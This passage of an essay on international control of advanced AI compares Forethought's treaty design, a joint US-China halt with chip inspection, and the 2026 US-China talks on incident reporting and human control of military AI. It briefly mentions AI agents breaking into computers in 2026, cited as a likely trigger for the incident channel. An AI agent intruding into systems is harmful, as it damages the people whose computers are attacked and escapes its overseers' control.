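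The timing could be worse for the allies than it was with Intelsat. Forethought's draft treaty postpones the permanent agreement until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. The United States could accept a smaller share of Intelsat in 1973 because satellites had not given it the power to ignore its partners. Five years after AGI, it might have that power. The allies would therefore do better to insist on permanent terms before AGI arrives.

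Countries outside the founding group that stopped training advanced models would receive cheap access to the AI, a promise that the project would not use it to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 percent of equity set aside for them. Half of that equity would be divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, Peru would own about 0.05 percent of the project, though it has about 0.4 percent of the world's people. Forethought concedes that leaving most of the world out of the founding group is unjust, but says it may be the only feasible way to get any international control.

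The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes would give the allies fewer formal powers. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the members would not vote jointly on what the American government or an American company built. A member that objected could leave, but leaving would not stop a project that had already succeeded.

Both plans would exclude China at first. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for Beijing to join later, and assumes that Washington would refuse to accept China as a founder. Countries that kept training their own models would lose all AI-related trade. Beijing might see this as much like Baruch's plan, with American allies in the majority and the United States in control until some later stage.

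### Halting together, or staying level

Under a joint halt, neither country would build a superintelligence until both agreed that people could control it. Both governments would keep roughly the power they have now, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A halt would not help the Uyghurs, and it would delay medical advances for everyone.

Each side would have to verify that the other had stopped. The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from few factories and use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips. But the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer millions of harmless questions, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, and both governments would worry about letting a rival see that. Acheson and Lilienthal had the same problem with uranium, which can be used in power plants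 or bombs. Their solution could work here too, with an international body running the largest data centres and renting them out for permitted work.

Inspectors could safely miss less cheating as training methods improved. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forbidden training run takes three months on a million chips. A government that hid ten thousand chips would need 25 years to finish it. But if better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, then after four years the hidden chips could finish the run in under four months. A lasting halt would therefore have to limit research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect. The halt would also have to cover other countries as the computing power needed fell.

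The alternative that needs the least trust is for both countries to build powerful AI without either getting far enough ahead to dictate to the other. The Cold War is the obvious model. Drexel notes that hardly anyone in 1945 could have foreseen the test bans, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons or the international inspectors that followed. The two rivals built these controls out of self-interest, and he thinks clever nuclear diplomacy contributed more to the American victory than nuclear superiority.

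A balance of power gives smaller countries some room to bargain. When the United States withdrew its offer to finance Egypt's Aswan Dam in 1956, Egypt eventually got the money from the Soviet Union. But the rivals also fought in Korea and Vietnam, and the people who lived there suffered terribly. A balance between countries also does not protect people from their own governments.

Shared control may not be stable, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a short lead into a decisive one. To prevent that, the two governments might need to limit how fast each develops AI, which would require much of the same inspection as a halt.

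### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

So far the two governments have agreed on much less than this. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials still call it artificial intelligence.

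The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, is a good precedent for such a channel. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But the Greek magazine InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the AI channel and did not define which incidents would trigger it or what each side would have to disclose.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries' present relationship allowed.

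Beijing presents the talks as part of a broader effort at global AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In 2023 Xi proposed principles that gave all countries an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai.

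These proposals offer a Kenyan or a Peruvian more formal equality than Forethought's 52 percent does. They also serve China's interests, because American chip controls are the kind of exclusion Xi opposes, and China would keep its veto over anything that went to the Security Council. Beijing has been much vaguer about who would inspect its own laboratories. Forethought expects a UN-led project to be more legitimate than its own version and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock.

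On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

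The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific military limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement Bessent described.

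It is also unclear what either country would have to do. The agreement might require a commander to approve every strike, or it might let one general approve an operation in which machines choose thousands of targets. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more decisions, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

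Trump's remarks support both cooperation and competition with China. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous for Major Military Actions’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and then said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he also said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would conflict with Forethought's plan to put half the project's computers in allied countries.

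The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, and the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. By the last week of November, the two countries had a promised channel, a plan to compare testing methods and an unwritten understanding about weapons. These could make an accident less dangerous, but they don't limit what either country may build or give either country a say over the other's AI.

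### A world authority, cheating and delay

Sharing control could create the same concentration of power that people fear from a single winner. If nine governments own the only superintelligence, no outside power could stop them. In *AI 2027*, a merger that begins as a safety measure leaves a committee in charge of the world.

Forethought replies that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so most of them are unlikely to want it at once. Suppose one leader in four would seize unchecked power if possible. If the leaders of the nine founding members were independent of one another, the chance that at least six would do so would be about 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for a single leader.

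That advantage depends on the plotters needing six governments. An American president who could take over the data centres would need only one, and the risk would return to about 25 percent. The switches and the divided model therefore matter more than the voting shares. Leaders could also become less independent over time if they all relied on advice from the same AI.

A joint halt raises much less worry about concentrated power. Inspectors who can count chips and order a data centre to close have considerable power, but they do not own a superintelligence, and governments could expel them. The danger would grow if the inspectors' agency later became responsible for building one.

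Cheating is a more serious problem for a halt. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. That treaty had no inspectors, but the 1987 treaty abolishing American and Soviet medium-range missiles did, and both countries destroyed the missiles they had declared. Inspection only has to catch a large violation before the cheater gains a decisive lead, while the other side can still resume its own work. That is plausible for big data centres over the first few years, but much less so for research after that.

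Time may be the hardest constraint. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bomb. Intelsat was quicker, taking two years to get from the American law to the first agreements and five more to reach global coverage, but Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. American leaders would have the most reason to share control if they expected an intelligence explosion, but Forethought itself thinks they are unlikely to expect one. It recommends preparing detailed plans now, in case some event suddenly changes the politics.

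The AI break-ins of 2026 were a small test of that idea. They led companies to pause within weeks and probably helped get the two governments talking, but the governments still avoided binding limits. It might take a much worse accident to change that, and nobody can count on surviving it. Still, trying to reach an agreement has few downsides, provided neither country speeds up or gives up its position in the meantime. In niplav's model, seeking an international project also came out better than racing, even if success was unlikely. The early steps, such as registering chips and reporting incidents, would be useful even if no larger agreement followed.
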